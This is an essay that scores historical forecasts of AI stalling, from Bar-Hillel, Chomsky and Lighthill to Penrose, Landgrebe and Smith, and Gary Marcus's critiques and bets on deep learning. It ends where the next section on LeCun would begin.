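In the late 1980s Jelinek's group at IBM applied the statistical methods it had developed for speech to translation. To translate a French sentence f, the program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of P(e) × P(f | e). The first factor is the probability of e as a piece of English, and the second is the probability that e would be translated as f. The group estimated both from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages, without anyone writing a grammar. In a test published in 1990, the program translated 48 percent of 73 sentences acceptably.

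Such a program still had no information about the size of a toy box. To translate Bar-Hillel's sentence into French, it would have to choose between *stylo*, a writing pen, and *parc*, which means both a playpen and a park. If it scored the French three words at a time, it would probably pick *dans le parc*, because that phrase is very common. The translation would be right only by luck, and the program might well use *parc* in a sentence about ink in a pen, where *stylo* is correct.

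Macklovitch "call[ed] in the bets" on Bar-Hillel's predictions about machine translation at a conference in 1995. He knew of no estimate that gave machine translation more than 5 percent of the translation market. It was worthwhile only where the language was very restricted, as in Canadian weather bulletins, or where readers would accept poor quality. Programs that could reason about the world worked only on toy examples. He counted statistical translation among the new approaches, but expected full automation to remain marginal, at least for "many, many years to come." By then, Bar-Hillel's broad forecast had looked correct for 35 years.

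In 2016 Google began to replace its statistical translation system with a neural network. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that their network translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Other researchers soon found that judges who compared whole documents, rather than separate sentences, still preferred the human translations. Networks of that period mostly translated one sentence at a time, so they could not use earlier sentences in a story to decide how to translate a later word.

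Large language models removed much of that limitation because they process the whole passage. They also learn from so much text that facts about boxes, playpens and ink affect their predictions, even though nobody listed them. The leading models of 2026 correctly handle "The box was in the pen", and the inkstand in either position. Since 2024, general-purpose language models have been among the strongest entrants in the Conference on Machine Translation's annual contest. The contest's 2025 report is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

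Machines now translate ordinary and scientific prose in widely used languages as well as the average qualified translator, which was Bar-Hillel's standard. They do worse on literature and in languages with little written text, and people still check translations of contracts and medical instructions. His forecast was therefore correct for hand-written grammars but not for computers in general.

Bar-Hillel also gave a warning that has held up better. Some groups in the 1950s wanted programs to choose the most frequent translation of each word, which would give smooth text that was right perhaps 95 percent of the time. He feared that readers would miss the errors because the text read so well. Neural networks have made this problem common, since a language model's mistranslations are usually fluent.

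### Critics who dismissed the statistical approach

Critics of single approaches were not reliably right, since the critics of statistical methods were wrong. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the best-known attack on these methods in a reply to the philosopher W. V. Quine, published in a journal in 1968 and in a book in 1969. He wrote that the notion of the "probability of a sentence" was "an entirely useless one". He argued that the chance of his producing any given English sentence could not be told apart from the chance of his producing a given Japanese one, an argument Quine quotes in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970).

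The arithmetic supports Chomsky. If each word has on average a 1 in 100 chance of following the words before it, a particular twenty-word sentence has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by listening to people talk. Quine answered that Chomsky had forgotten about circumstances. He wrote that solubility in water would also be a useless idea if people defined it as the chance of a thing dissolving whether or not it was in water.

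A language model also works with probabilities in given circumstances, which in its case are the words so far:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is large enough to estimate from data, and the program only has to compare the products. This let the spelling program in Manning's lecture rank "actress" above "across" even though both probabilities were tiny.

Chomsky's remark is barely a forecast, because he was arguing about what speakers know, not about engineering, and he named no task at which a statistical program would fail. In the 1950s he had given a more technical argument, that a program that looks at only n words at a time cannot connect words further apart than that. In "The man who said that the prices were rising is arriving today", the verb "is" has to agree with "man", eight words earlier. Chomsky also proved that no machine with a fixed,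 finite memory can handle clauses nested inside one another to any depth.

Both results are still correct. The mistake, as with Minsky and Papert's theorems, was to assume that a method that could not handle certain cases would not be useful. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, Church (2011) reports that attempts to deal with rare long-distance connections usually broke more sentences than they fixed. Church helped revive statistical methods in the late 1980s, and he recalls that he and the others involved wanted to do something simple with the text that had become available rather than do nothing.

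Pierce's criticism was closer to a forecast. In 1969, three years after the ALPAC report, he published a two-page letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?" He objected that researchers' success rates were hard to interpret, because a program that got 95 percent of words right under one set of conditions did far worse under another. He found it "not easy to see a practical, economically sound application" for recognisers of that quality. He also called matching patterns of sound a form of "artful deception", "apt to succeed better and more quickly than science".

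His first objection was fair, and researchers were still reporting a large gap between laboratory and everyday conditions in 1993. But IBM's statistical recognisers, which relied on the kind of pattern matching he disliked, led to dictation on home computers by the end of the 1990s. On a strict reading, Pierce was judging the recognisers of 1969, and he conceded that the deception might succeed. The letter was still bad advice about which approach to drop. In 1988 an anonymous reviewer gave similar advice about the IBM group's first paper on translation, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science".

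Church groups Pierce, Chomsky and Minsky together as critics of methods that later came back. He says their arguments led to severe losses of funding in speech recognition, machine translation and machine learning. The debate was unequal, because Pierce was a senior executive and some of his opponents were junior academics about to be denied tenure. When the methods returned, their supporters mostly ignored the old objections. Church checked three leading textbooks and found that none mentioned Pierce and only one mentioned Minsky's criticism of perceptrons.

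Church wanted students to learn these objections because he expected them to matter again. He thought the next generation of researchers would run short of easy problems for simple statistical methods, and that translation programs would use "richer and richer linguistic representations". *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) describes how the field had moved from information theory to logic and then back to statistics, so another swing was a reasonable guess. Instead, researchers dropped most of the remaining hand-made linguistics and trained larger networks. Chomsky's objection did point to a real weakness of word counts, but these networks handle long-distance agreement well because they have a better way of learning from text, without a hand-written grammar.

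### Expert systems and the warnings of 1984

Bar-Hillel noted in 1962 that hand-written grammars needed many more rules for each gain in accuracy, and he called the growth "astronomic". One of the best programs of the day had recently taken twelve minutes to analyse a 35-word sentence. Expert systems ran into the same difficulty twenty years later.

The best example is R1, the program that DEC later called XCON. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it in the late 1970s to check orders for DEC's VAX computers. A customer's order was a list of parts. R1 had to add anything missing, decide which cabinet and slot each part went in, and work out the cables. For example, if a disk drive that connects to two controllers was unassigned, and two suitable controllers had nothing attached to them, one rule attached the drive to both. The task was unusually suitable for rules because R1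 usually had enough information at each step to make the right decision, so it rarely had to undo one.

Collecting the rules was slow because experts can solve a problem without being able to say how, and they tend to remember an exception only when they see a program get it wrong. McDermott's team therefore had to keep showing R1's configurations to DEC's engineers and correcting the rules. The corrections never ended, because DEC kept introducing new products. New rules could also interfere with old ones. The program started with 480 rules, which form 114,960 pairs. Few of those pairs contain rules that affect each other, but a programmer who adds a rule has to find which existing rules it interacts with. R1 eventually had thousands of rules, which helps explain why DEC needed so many people to maintain its expert systems.

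Expert systems were also brittle: they worked well on the cases their authors had foreseen and failed badly just outside them. John McCarthy gave an example in 1984. If a doctor told MYCIN, the blood-infection program, that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of dehydration long before then. MYCIN's rules linked bacteria to drugs but contained nothing about what a patient is or why patients are treated, so the program could not detect that its advice was absurd.

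Other founders of the field gave warnings in the same year. In the *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky and Schank also said that truly significant advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming. This fits Schank's complaint to the 1984 conference panel that too few people were working on the hard problems. Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who built R1), who chaired the panel, warned mainly about a loss of funding, not a stall.

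Minsky and Schank's statement is among the clearest forecasts on record that one approach to AI would stall. They said that progress depended on a different method, while many critics do not say whether another method might succeed. The success of a program built in a new way would therefore support their forecast. Their reason also concerned the method itself, since cheaper computers could run more rules but could not supply the knowledge that the rules lacked. The forecast's weakness is that "truly significant" advances could mean almost anything, and they gave no date.

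Both critics were right on any reasonable interpretation of their forecasts. Feigenbaum had hoped that expert systems would equal a professional's judgement, but they did so only in narrow tasks with stable, well-understood procedures. The industry kept growing for several years after the warning and had good reason to make the programs less brittle, so neglect cannot explain the result. But neither critic predicted that neural networks would be the successor, and Minsky was still warning in 1988 that they would scale badly. Neural networks later learned much of the everyday knowledge that MYCIN lacked from text, without anyone interviewing experts.

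DEC used R1 throughout the 1980s for the job McDermott designed it to do. After the term "expert system" went out of fashion, programmers kept writing if-then rules for tax returns, insurance claims and product orders. Hospital software still uses such rules to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations.

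## Forecasts that AI as a whole would stall

Minsky and Schank expected a better kind of program to succeed where expert systems fell short. Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who surveyed AI in 1972, was more pessimistic and doubted that any method would produce a general-purpose intelligent machine before the end of the century. Other critics gave no date and argued that computers would never match people. Lighthill's main forecast came true, while several of the undated ones have fared badly, and much of the difference comes from how far ahead each critic forecast.

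### Lighthill's categories and the combinatorial explosion

The Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research in British universities, asked Lighthill for the survey. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) explains that the council feared AI was not delivering what researchers had promised, while Edinburgh and Sussex wanted money for expensive American computers. The council said it wanted an unbiased outsider, but Bushell cites work by the historian Jon Agar showing that the council strongly hinted to Lighthill what it expected him to find.

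After two months of reading and talking to researchers, Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the field into three categories:

- Category A, advanced automation, aims to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, translating or assembling products.
- Category C, computer-based study of the central nervous system, uses programs as models of how brains and minds work.
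- Category B, building robots, is supposed to form a bridge between the other two. By a robot Lighthill meant anything that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, so a program that stacked imaginary blocks counted as one.

Lighthill found some respectable results in automation and in the study of the brain, though fewer than people had hoped. He thought the work on robots was failing, and since only that work held the field together, he doubted that AI was a single field.

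He blamed the disappointments mainly on the "combinatorial explosion". As a program stores more facts, the number of ways to combine them grows much faster. A program that looks for useful groups of five facts among 100 has about 75 million groups to consider. With 1,000 facts, it has about 8.25 trillion, or 110,000 times as many.

The council printed the survey with four replies in *Lighthill 1973 Report* (Lighthill and Sutherland, 1973). In one reply, Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, described the same problem in terms of the exponential growth of search. With ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time.

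Programs got round the combinatorial explosion by using heuristics, or rules of thumb, which Lighthill regarded as human knowledge that a programmer had put in. A chess program, for example, judged positions by a formula that people had worked out. He concluded that programs did well only in narrow areas where people had supplied a great deal of detailed knowledge. He admired SHRDLU, Winograd's program about toy blocks, but wrote that the explosion would "violently" oppose any attempt to extend its methods to a much wider world.

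### Scoring what Lighthill wrote

Lighthill looked about twenty-five years ahead. He considered anything beyond the end of the century too uncertain to mention, let alone to use in deciding what research to support. The end of 2000 is therefore the fairest deadline for his undated forecasts.

| What Lighthill wrote in 1972 | Score at the end of 2000 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| It is unrealistic to expect general systems that learn and handle a large knowledge base in the 20th century | Right | Large language models have fitted the description since about 2020 |
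| Recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach" | Wrong: machines read cheques and addresses | Phones read ordinary handwriting |
| Learning to recognise words from many speakers looks feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits | Wrong: home computers took dictation | Recognition works for most speakers without training |
| The outlook is poor for translation programs versatile enough to be commercially valuable | Mostly right: they had a very small share of the market | Neural networks made them valuable |
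| The 1970s are the wrong decade to start work on teaching programs that converse from a large knowledge base | Right | Language models do this |
| AI will split into separate fields, each tied to its applications, within about 25 years | Half right | Neural networks brought the fields closer together again |

The first forecast matters most because it covers every method. Lighthill presented it as the general conclusion of people who had studied the work. He contrasted it with letters from "able and respected scientists", who thought that an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill was right, and neither of the scientists' predictions had come true by 2000. Cyc had a large knowledge base by then, but people had typed it in. Statistical programs learned, but each did only one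 kind of job.

His mistakes about speech and handwriting show that he relied too heavily on the combinatorial explosion. The explosion makes a program too slow if it examines combinations one at a time, but many programs don't have to. Speech recognisers came to keep only the best route to each possible state at each moment. With 1,000 states and 100 moments there are 1,000¹⁰⁰ routes, but the program needs only about 100 million calculations (1,000 × 1,000 × 100). Networks that read handwriting avoid the search by learning from examples.

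Scoring Lighthill's forecast that AI would split into separate fields is partly a matter of taste. By 1997 speech, vision and robotics had their own conferences and methods, as he expected, but universities still taught AI as one subject. The forecast is also more about how researchers organise themselves than about what machines can do.

Lighthill's pessimistic survey led to cuts in British research, but those cuts cannot explain why nobody anywhere built a general learning system by 2000. Donald Michie, who founded the Edinburgh group, pointed out in his printed reply that the American effort was at least twenty times as large as the British one.

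### McCarthy's reply and the television debate

In the printed replies, Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh agreed with much of the survey. Sutherland objected that "B" ought to stand for basic research, which had its own goals. He called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could cope with large knowledge bases "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet know how much heuristics could do.

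McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, made a similar complaint about the categories. He thought AI was mainly the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver was a person, an animal or a machine. Lighthill's scheme had no place for that. McCarthy added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that ways of reducing it were usually called heuristics.

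These are good answers to the charge that the research was pointless, but they hardly address the forecast. McCarthy gave no date by which a general system would exist. He called AI "only moderately successful" so far and thought it still lacked a fully general way to represent information.

McCarthy defended AI as a whole but wrongly predicted that one approach to chess would stall, a forecast that turned out worse than Lighthill's. He wrote that better methods of searching through moves would not be enough for master-level chess, because a program would also have to recognise the patterns behind "chess ideas". In 1983 Belle, a machine built at Bell Laboratories, reached master level mainly by searching very fast.

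In June 1973 Lighthill debated McCarthy, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London for the BBC series *Controversy*. In each programme, a speaker put a contentious thesis to a panel of opponents and an audience (Cole 2017). The BBC's programme text, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, describes Lighthill as "very pessimistic" about using computers, "even the very largest", to give robots anything like human intelligence.

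The television thesis, that the general-purpose robot is a mirage, had no deadline: it implied that such a robot would never be built. McCarthy's notes for the evening, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), include the reply that making machines as intelligent as people may take a long time, so there is little reason to call the field a failure after 25 years. This is a strong reply to the programme's title, but it doesn't address the forecast in the survey, which stopped at 2000. Large language models are strong evidence against the television thesis if a robot can be a program, as in Lighthill's own definition. If a robot must have a body, the thesis remains open.

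### Forecasts with a clear bar

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess player whom Lighthill later consulted, bet McCarthy and Michie that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. This is the best example of a forecast with a deadline that applied to every kind of machine. McCarthy mentioned his own £250 stake in the review and admitted that he would not be extremely surprised to lose it. In 1978 Levy beat the strongest program, Chess 4.7, by 3½ points to 1½ and collected his winnings.

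Levy's forecast allowed programmers to use any method, and everyone could agree on what would count as success. He then helped put up a prize, with no time limit, for the first program to beat him. Deep Thought won it in 1989 by four games to none. If Levy had bet in 1968 that no program would ever beat him, he would have lost, even though his opinion of chess programs at the time would have been the same.

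Other forecasts about games failed:

- In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought it would need general intelligence, and might then get bored with chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing else.
- In 1988 a journalist asked Garry Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster in a tournament before 2000. He answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen later that year.
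- In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. It took 19.

Predictions about broader abilities did better. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited a study group on the future needs of the US Air Force, whose estimate Muehlhauser quotes. It estimated that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980, which proved correct. The 1972 survey of computer scientists is better evidence, because it was not limited to people who later became famous for being right or wrong. The 42 percent who expected human-level machines to take more than fifty years were in effect forecasting that no method would succeed by 2022. They were right, and the 59 percent who gave earlier dates were wrong (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding).

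These people may have expected slow progress rather than a stall. Levy's bet doesn't show that he expected a stall either, since chess programs improved throughout the ten years.

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, made a narrower forecast in The New York Review of Books in 1983, about Japan's ten-year project to build intelligent computers. He expected remarkable hardware, but thought the project's chances of anything like full success were "very dim" if words like "judgment" and "understanding" had their usual meanings. The project ended in the 1990s without machines that could converse or reason as its planners had hoped. Weizenbaum was right, but his forecast covered only the Japanese project, so it is weak evidence about forecasts for the whole field.

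Forecasts that AI as a whole would stall have therefore come true fairly often when they gave a date. Lighthill's main forecast, Levy's bet and the long estimates in the 1972 survey all proved correct, as did ALPAC's forecast about translation in the near future. Most of the forecasts that clearly failed were about games, perhaps partly because a game has a definite winner, which makes an error hard to deny.

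### Taube on machines that translate and learn

Mortimer Taube, a librarian with a doctorate in philosophy, published one of the first books against AI as a whole, *Computers and Common Sense* (1961). Its targets include machines that translate, learn as people learn, make decisions or carry out any intelligent operation that a person can. Taube's two main premises are that a computer can only manipulate symbols by formal rules and that people do not translate, learn or judge by such rules. *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (Bardi, 2024) describes how he applied this argument to the General Problem Solver, whose abstract rules he thought had little to do with how people use context.

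Taube also complained that researchers were treating possibilities as results. When scientists accept explanations merely because nothing rules them out, he wrote, science becomes "indistinguishable from superstition". This was a partly fair description of AI in 1961. It fits Herbert Simon's claim that machines already thought and created, and Bar-Hillel had made a similar complaint about machine translation the year before.

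Taube predicted that machines would fail to perform well at translation, and he was wrong. His claim about learning is harder to score, because someone who denies that machines learn "in the same sense as humans" can accept every result a machine achieves and still say that it has not really learned. The main objection to both claims, which also applies to Dreyfus's broad conclusion, is that a computer can follow formal rules at every step without anyone having rules for the task. Taube was entitled to ask for evidence that machines would succeed, but the lack of it in 1961 was not evidence that they never would.

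### Arguments from Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to prove that there is something no machine can do. He started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any consistent formal system S that is strong enough for simple arithmetic. A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving further statements, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

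Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that in effect states "S cannot prove G". If S could prove G, then G would be a false statement about S's own proofs, and proving it would lead to a contradiction inside S. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove G. Since this is what G states, G is true.

Lucas added two premises. First, every machine is the physical counterpart of some formal system, because it has a finite number of parts and types of operation. Second, a person can see that the machine's sentence G is true. He concluded that a person can do something the machine cannot, so no machine is a complete model of the mind. Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't change this, because it makes a new machine with a new sentence of the same kind.

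The second premise is the weak point. A person can prove only that if S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that too. To assert G itself, the person has to know that S is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that S, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. If the mind is a machine, a person has the same limitation with his own system. Lucas replied that people may reasonably assume they are consistent, since they drop contradictions when they notice them. But this doesn't prove that they are consistent, and a programmer could give a machine the same assumption about a simpler machine.

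The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes two other objections. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person might be a machine so complicated that no one could work out sentence G for it. C. H. Whiteley pointed to the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, but everyone else can see that it is true. By Lucas's reasoning, everyone else can do something that Lucas's mind cannot. Whiteley's reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), compared the argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick".

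Lucas hardly forecast that AI would stall. He wrote that people could, or one day would, build machines to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect. The only failure he predicted was that a machine could not produce its own sentence G as true. He protected even that claim by definition, because if a very complex device got the answer right, he would say that it had stopped being a machine. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) looked back on the paper as an attempt to show that minds are not Turing machines, the idealised computers of mathematical logic. He ruled out so little that no advance in AI since 1961 has contradicted him.

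The physicist Roger Penrose drew a stronger conclusion in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He argued that mathematicians see some truths by an insight that no step-by-step procedure can reproduce. Since he thought the brain obeys the laws of physics, he concluded that those laws must include something a computer cannot calculate, probably in a future theory that joins quantum mechanics and gravity. People would therefore eventually be able to tell that a computer imitating a person was a computer. This forecast is about performance and covers every ordinary computer. Like Dreyfus in 1965, Penrose allowed that a quite different kind of device might succeed.

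The objections about consistency also apply to Penrose. The physicist Max Tegmark raised a separate objection in 2000, calculating that the quantum states Penrose's theory needs would break down in the warm brain within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too soon to affect thought. Penrose's colleague Stuart Hameroff and others dispute the assumptions behind that figure.

Penrose gave no date or task by which to judge his forecast. If the natural test is original mathematics, the language models that settled famous open problems in 2026 refute it. His argument, however, is strictly compatible with those results, because any theorem that follows from a fixed set of axioms has a finite proof, and a computer that lists all possible proofs will eventually reach it. Gödel's theorem guarantees that a given consistent machine will miss some truths, but not that these include any that mathematicians want to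 know.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They accept that computers do well at narrow tasks. Their case against general intelligence has four steps:

1. A machine with general intelligence would have to match what the human brain and mind can do.
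2. The brain and mind form a complex system, like the weather or an economy. Its parts affect one another, its surroundings constantly change it, and its future behaviour does not follow the same pattern as its past.
3. Nobody can write a mathematical model of such a system that is accurate enough to reproduce its behaviour.
4. A computer can run only mathematical models, so no computer can have general intelligence.

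Landgrebe and Smith said explicitly that their forecast is about performance. They argued that machines would not master human language, because an open-ended conversation can turn in directions that no model predicts. They also considered programs that learn, arguing that a network trained on a sample of cases is reliable only for new cases that resemble the sample, and that human life keeps producing cases that do not. Their forecast thus covers all software for all time, including methods that nobody has invented.

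The third step is much more plausible than the conclusion they draw from it. Reproducing a particular system is different from building another system with the same abilities. A weather program cannot predict whether it will rain in Buffalo on a given day next year, but it can generate a realistic year of weather. Similarly, a program can hold a good conversation without saying exactly what a particular person would have said. Its builders also don't need a mathematical theory of conversation, because training finds the weights. Experiments would then have to determine whether the training text covers enough of human life.

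Experimental results so far count against Landgrebe and Smith. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When they told GPT-4.5 to play a human character, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Five minutes is short, and a manner of speaking can fool judges. But people now hold long conversations with language models on subjects that neither side chose in advance, which is very close to what the book ruled out. Whether the broader claim about general intelligence holds depends on how strictly one defines the term.

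### How the horizon affects the score

A forecast that no machine will reach a given level of performance by a certain date can be right just because of the date it names. If one approach stalls and a later one reaches that level, the forecast is right if its date falls before that success and wrong if it falls after. In Go, the success came in 2016, when AlphaGo won. A critic in 1997 who said "not by 2010" would have been right, and one who said "not by 2020" would have been wrong, even if both had the same reasons.

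Lighthill's forecast ran only to the end of the twentieth century, which fell in a gap between leading approaches. The symbolic programs he studied had stalled as a route to general intelligence, and deep learning did not take the lead until 2012. He had no idea what would come next, but because he looked no further, he did not have to forecast the results of methods that nobody had yet invented.

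The risk that a forecast of failure will be proved wrong grows with time. If a task is possible, and each year there is a 3 percent chance that someone finds a way to do it, the chance that the forecast still holds after t years is 0.97ᵗ.

| Horizon | Chance that the forecast is right |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 74 percent |
| 25 years | 47 percent |
| 50 years | 22 percent |
| 100 years | 5 percent |
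| Never | 0 |

The 3 percent figure is invented, and the real chance varies with money, computing power and ideas. But as long as that chance does not fall towards zero, the forecast is almost certain to fail over a long enough period. If the task is impossible, every row should read 100 percent.

A forecast that AI will never do a task needs a proof of impossibility, or something close to one, while a ten-year forecast may need only a good knowledge of current methods. Repeated failures are evidence for a "never", but they cannot confirm it, and a single success refutes it. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the task was impossible or had a 3 percent chance of success each year should be 68 percent sure that it was impossible after 25 years without success, and 82 percent sure after 50. In 2015, decades of failure at Go would have justified growing confidence that the task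 was impossible, and that confidence would have proved misplaced a year later.

Optimists can also make their forecasts hard to disprove by choosing a wide range of dates. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that success in AI would require conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". That timing would be wrong only if AI succeeded before 1982 or had still not succeeded by 2477.

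## Forecasts about deep learning and large language models

McCarthy's forecast covered a range of 495 years, which made it hard to prove wrong. Most critics of deep learning have given no dates, but they have usually made clear that they doubt one approach and expect another to do better. Since 2012 they have named many tasks that networks could not do, and networks have often done those tasks within a few years. Their broader claim, that deep learning or language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, is still unresolved as of December 2026.

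### Doubts about deep learning from 2012 to 2018

In November 2012, soon after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, Gary Marcus wrote in The New Yorker that deep learning was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He expected it to have trouble with causes, logical inference and abstract ideas such as "sibling". Five years later, in *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) wrote that many of these concerns still held and that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall".

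Other prominent researchers had similar doubts. In December 2017 François Chollet, a Google engineer, wrote that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech. Geoffrey Hinton told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation because it depended on labelled examples, and Axios reported his view that "entirely new methods will probably have to be invented".

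Chollet was right that gains in vision had slowed, but by then networks made so few errors on ImageNet that there was little room to improve. Hinton's worry about labelled data was also reasonable, but language models were then trained on unlabelled text, still using back-propagation. In November 2020 Hinton told MIT Technology Review that deep learning would "be able to do everything".

Marcus listed ten limits and qualified nine of them with the words "thus far". For instance, deep learning needed enormous amounts of data, coped badly with small changes to a task, and struggled to infer anything a text left unstated. In one experiment he cited, sixteen programs answered questions about passages of text. When researchers added a misleading sentence to each passage, the programs' average accuracy fell from 75 percent to 36 percent.

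Marcus argued that most of the limits arose because networks can interpolate between their training examples but cannot extrapolate beyond them. He had drawn this conclusion in the 1990s after training small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks copied new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd number, turning 15 into 14, for example. All even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the output unit for the last digit had been off in every training example and never learned to switch on.

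His forecast is that deep learning alone won't reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it sets no deadline. Like his 2022 essay, it leaves open whether a hybrid with symbolic AI could. But he had considered a method much like the one behind language models, which learn by predicting the next word. He discussed networks that learn without labels by predicting the next frame of a video, and he saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference".

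Several of his examples can be checked:

| Task in the 2018 paper | What happened |
|---|---|
| Learning a new word, such as "schmister", from a definition | GPT-3 used invented words correctly after one definition in 2020 |
| Everyday questions, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin | Language models answer them easily |
| Eighth-grade science questions | Aristo, a program built on language models, got over 90 percent on multiple-choice questions in 2019 |
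| Recognising a stop sign that someone has lightly defaced, instead of taking it for a speed limit sign | Much better, but researchers can still fool networks with altered images |
| A robot that puts up tents and shelves by following instructions | Still a research goal |

The carrot question is the most damaging of these, because Marcus used it to argue that deep learning "has little to offer" on common sense. He thought such questions called for "entirely different sorts of tools", but a larger network trained on more text was enough to answer them.

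He also proposed a test in which a program carries over what it has learned from one game to another. Chollet later designed a similar test, ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that measures how well a program learns unfamiliar tasks. In its third version, players enter small games without being told the rules. GPT-6 Astra, released in autumn 2026, scored 99.9 percent on that version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The score is strong evidence against a general inability to handle novelty, but weaker evidence about extrapolation in Marcus's sense, since nobody outside the company can say how closely the training data resembled the games.

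### Marcus on scaling and his bets

In his 2022 Nautilus essay, Marcus argued specifically against scaling. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as the model, its data and its computing power grow. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that these scaling "laws" are only observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. He wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

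In one sense, diminishing returns were part of Kaplan's formula from the start. The formula makes the error roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. Using ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. Each further 11 percent fall requires another tenfold increase. These diminishing returns are consistent with the formula and are not a sign of a stall. The formula does not predict how much new ability each small fall in error brings, which is what matters.

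Marcus had good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable. When he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave it a story about someone who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3's continuation had the person drink the mixture and die. In a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by three to one. The optimists had also been wrong. In 2016 Hinton thought it obvious that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, but by 2022 it had not replaced any.

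Progress did not stall, and a year later GPT-4 handled stories like the one about the juice far better. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus replied that progress in some directions is not progress in all of them, and that he would raise the same concerns again. His concerns about truthfulness have held up better than those about reasoning, since language models still invent facts. In his interview with Communications of the ACM, he expected that his own remedy, combining neural networks with classical AI, would not be sufficient either, though it might get researchers "part of the way there".

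His most precise forecast came in his newsletter in May 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet. Marcus named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029, and would lose if it managed three of them:

- follow a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
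- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The bet is on "AI", so the other side could win with a hybrid or a wholly new kind of program. That makes it a field-wide forecast by the escape test, although the man who made it is best known for criticising one approach. In December 2024 he made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, on whether AI would manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. That list is harder because it includes writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel.

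Marcus could lose the 2022 bet. Models can already translate a good deal of research mathematics into a form that can be checked, and long programs and long novels are no longer far beyond their abilities. Marcus could dispute each result because the tests include the words "reliably", "arbitrary" and "bug-free". But he chose the tests himself, so it would be hard for him to argue that they are irrelevant to general intelligence.

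By November 2026 Marcus was writing more about the finances of generative AI. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he recalls warning since August 2023 that generative AI might prove a financial dud, because companies using similar techniques on similar data would end up in a price war. He allows that the models may be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested. Three days later, as technology shares fell, he wrote in *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026) that the bubble seemed to have popped. He may well be right, but this is a forecast about investors rather than about what the programs can do.

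### LeCun on text and on accumulating errors

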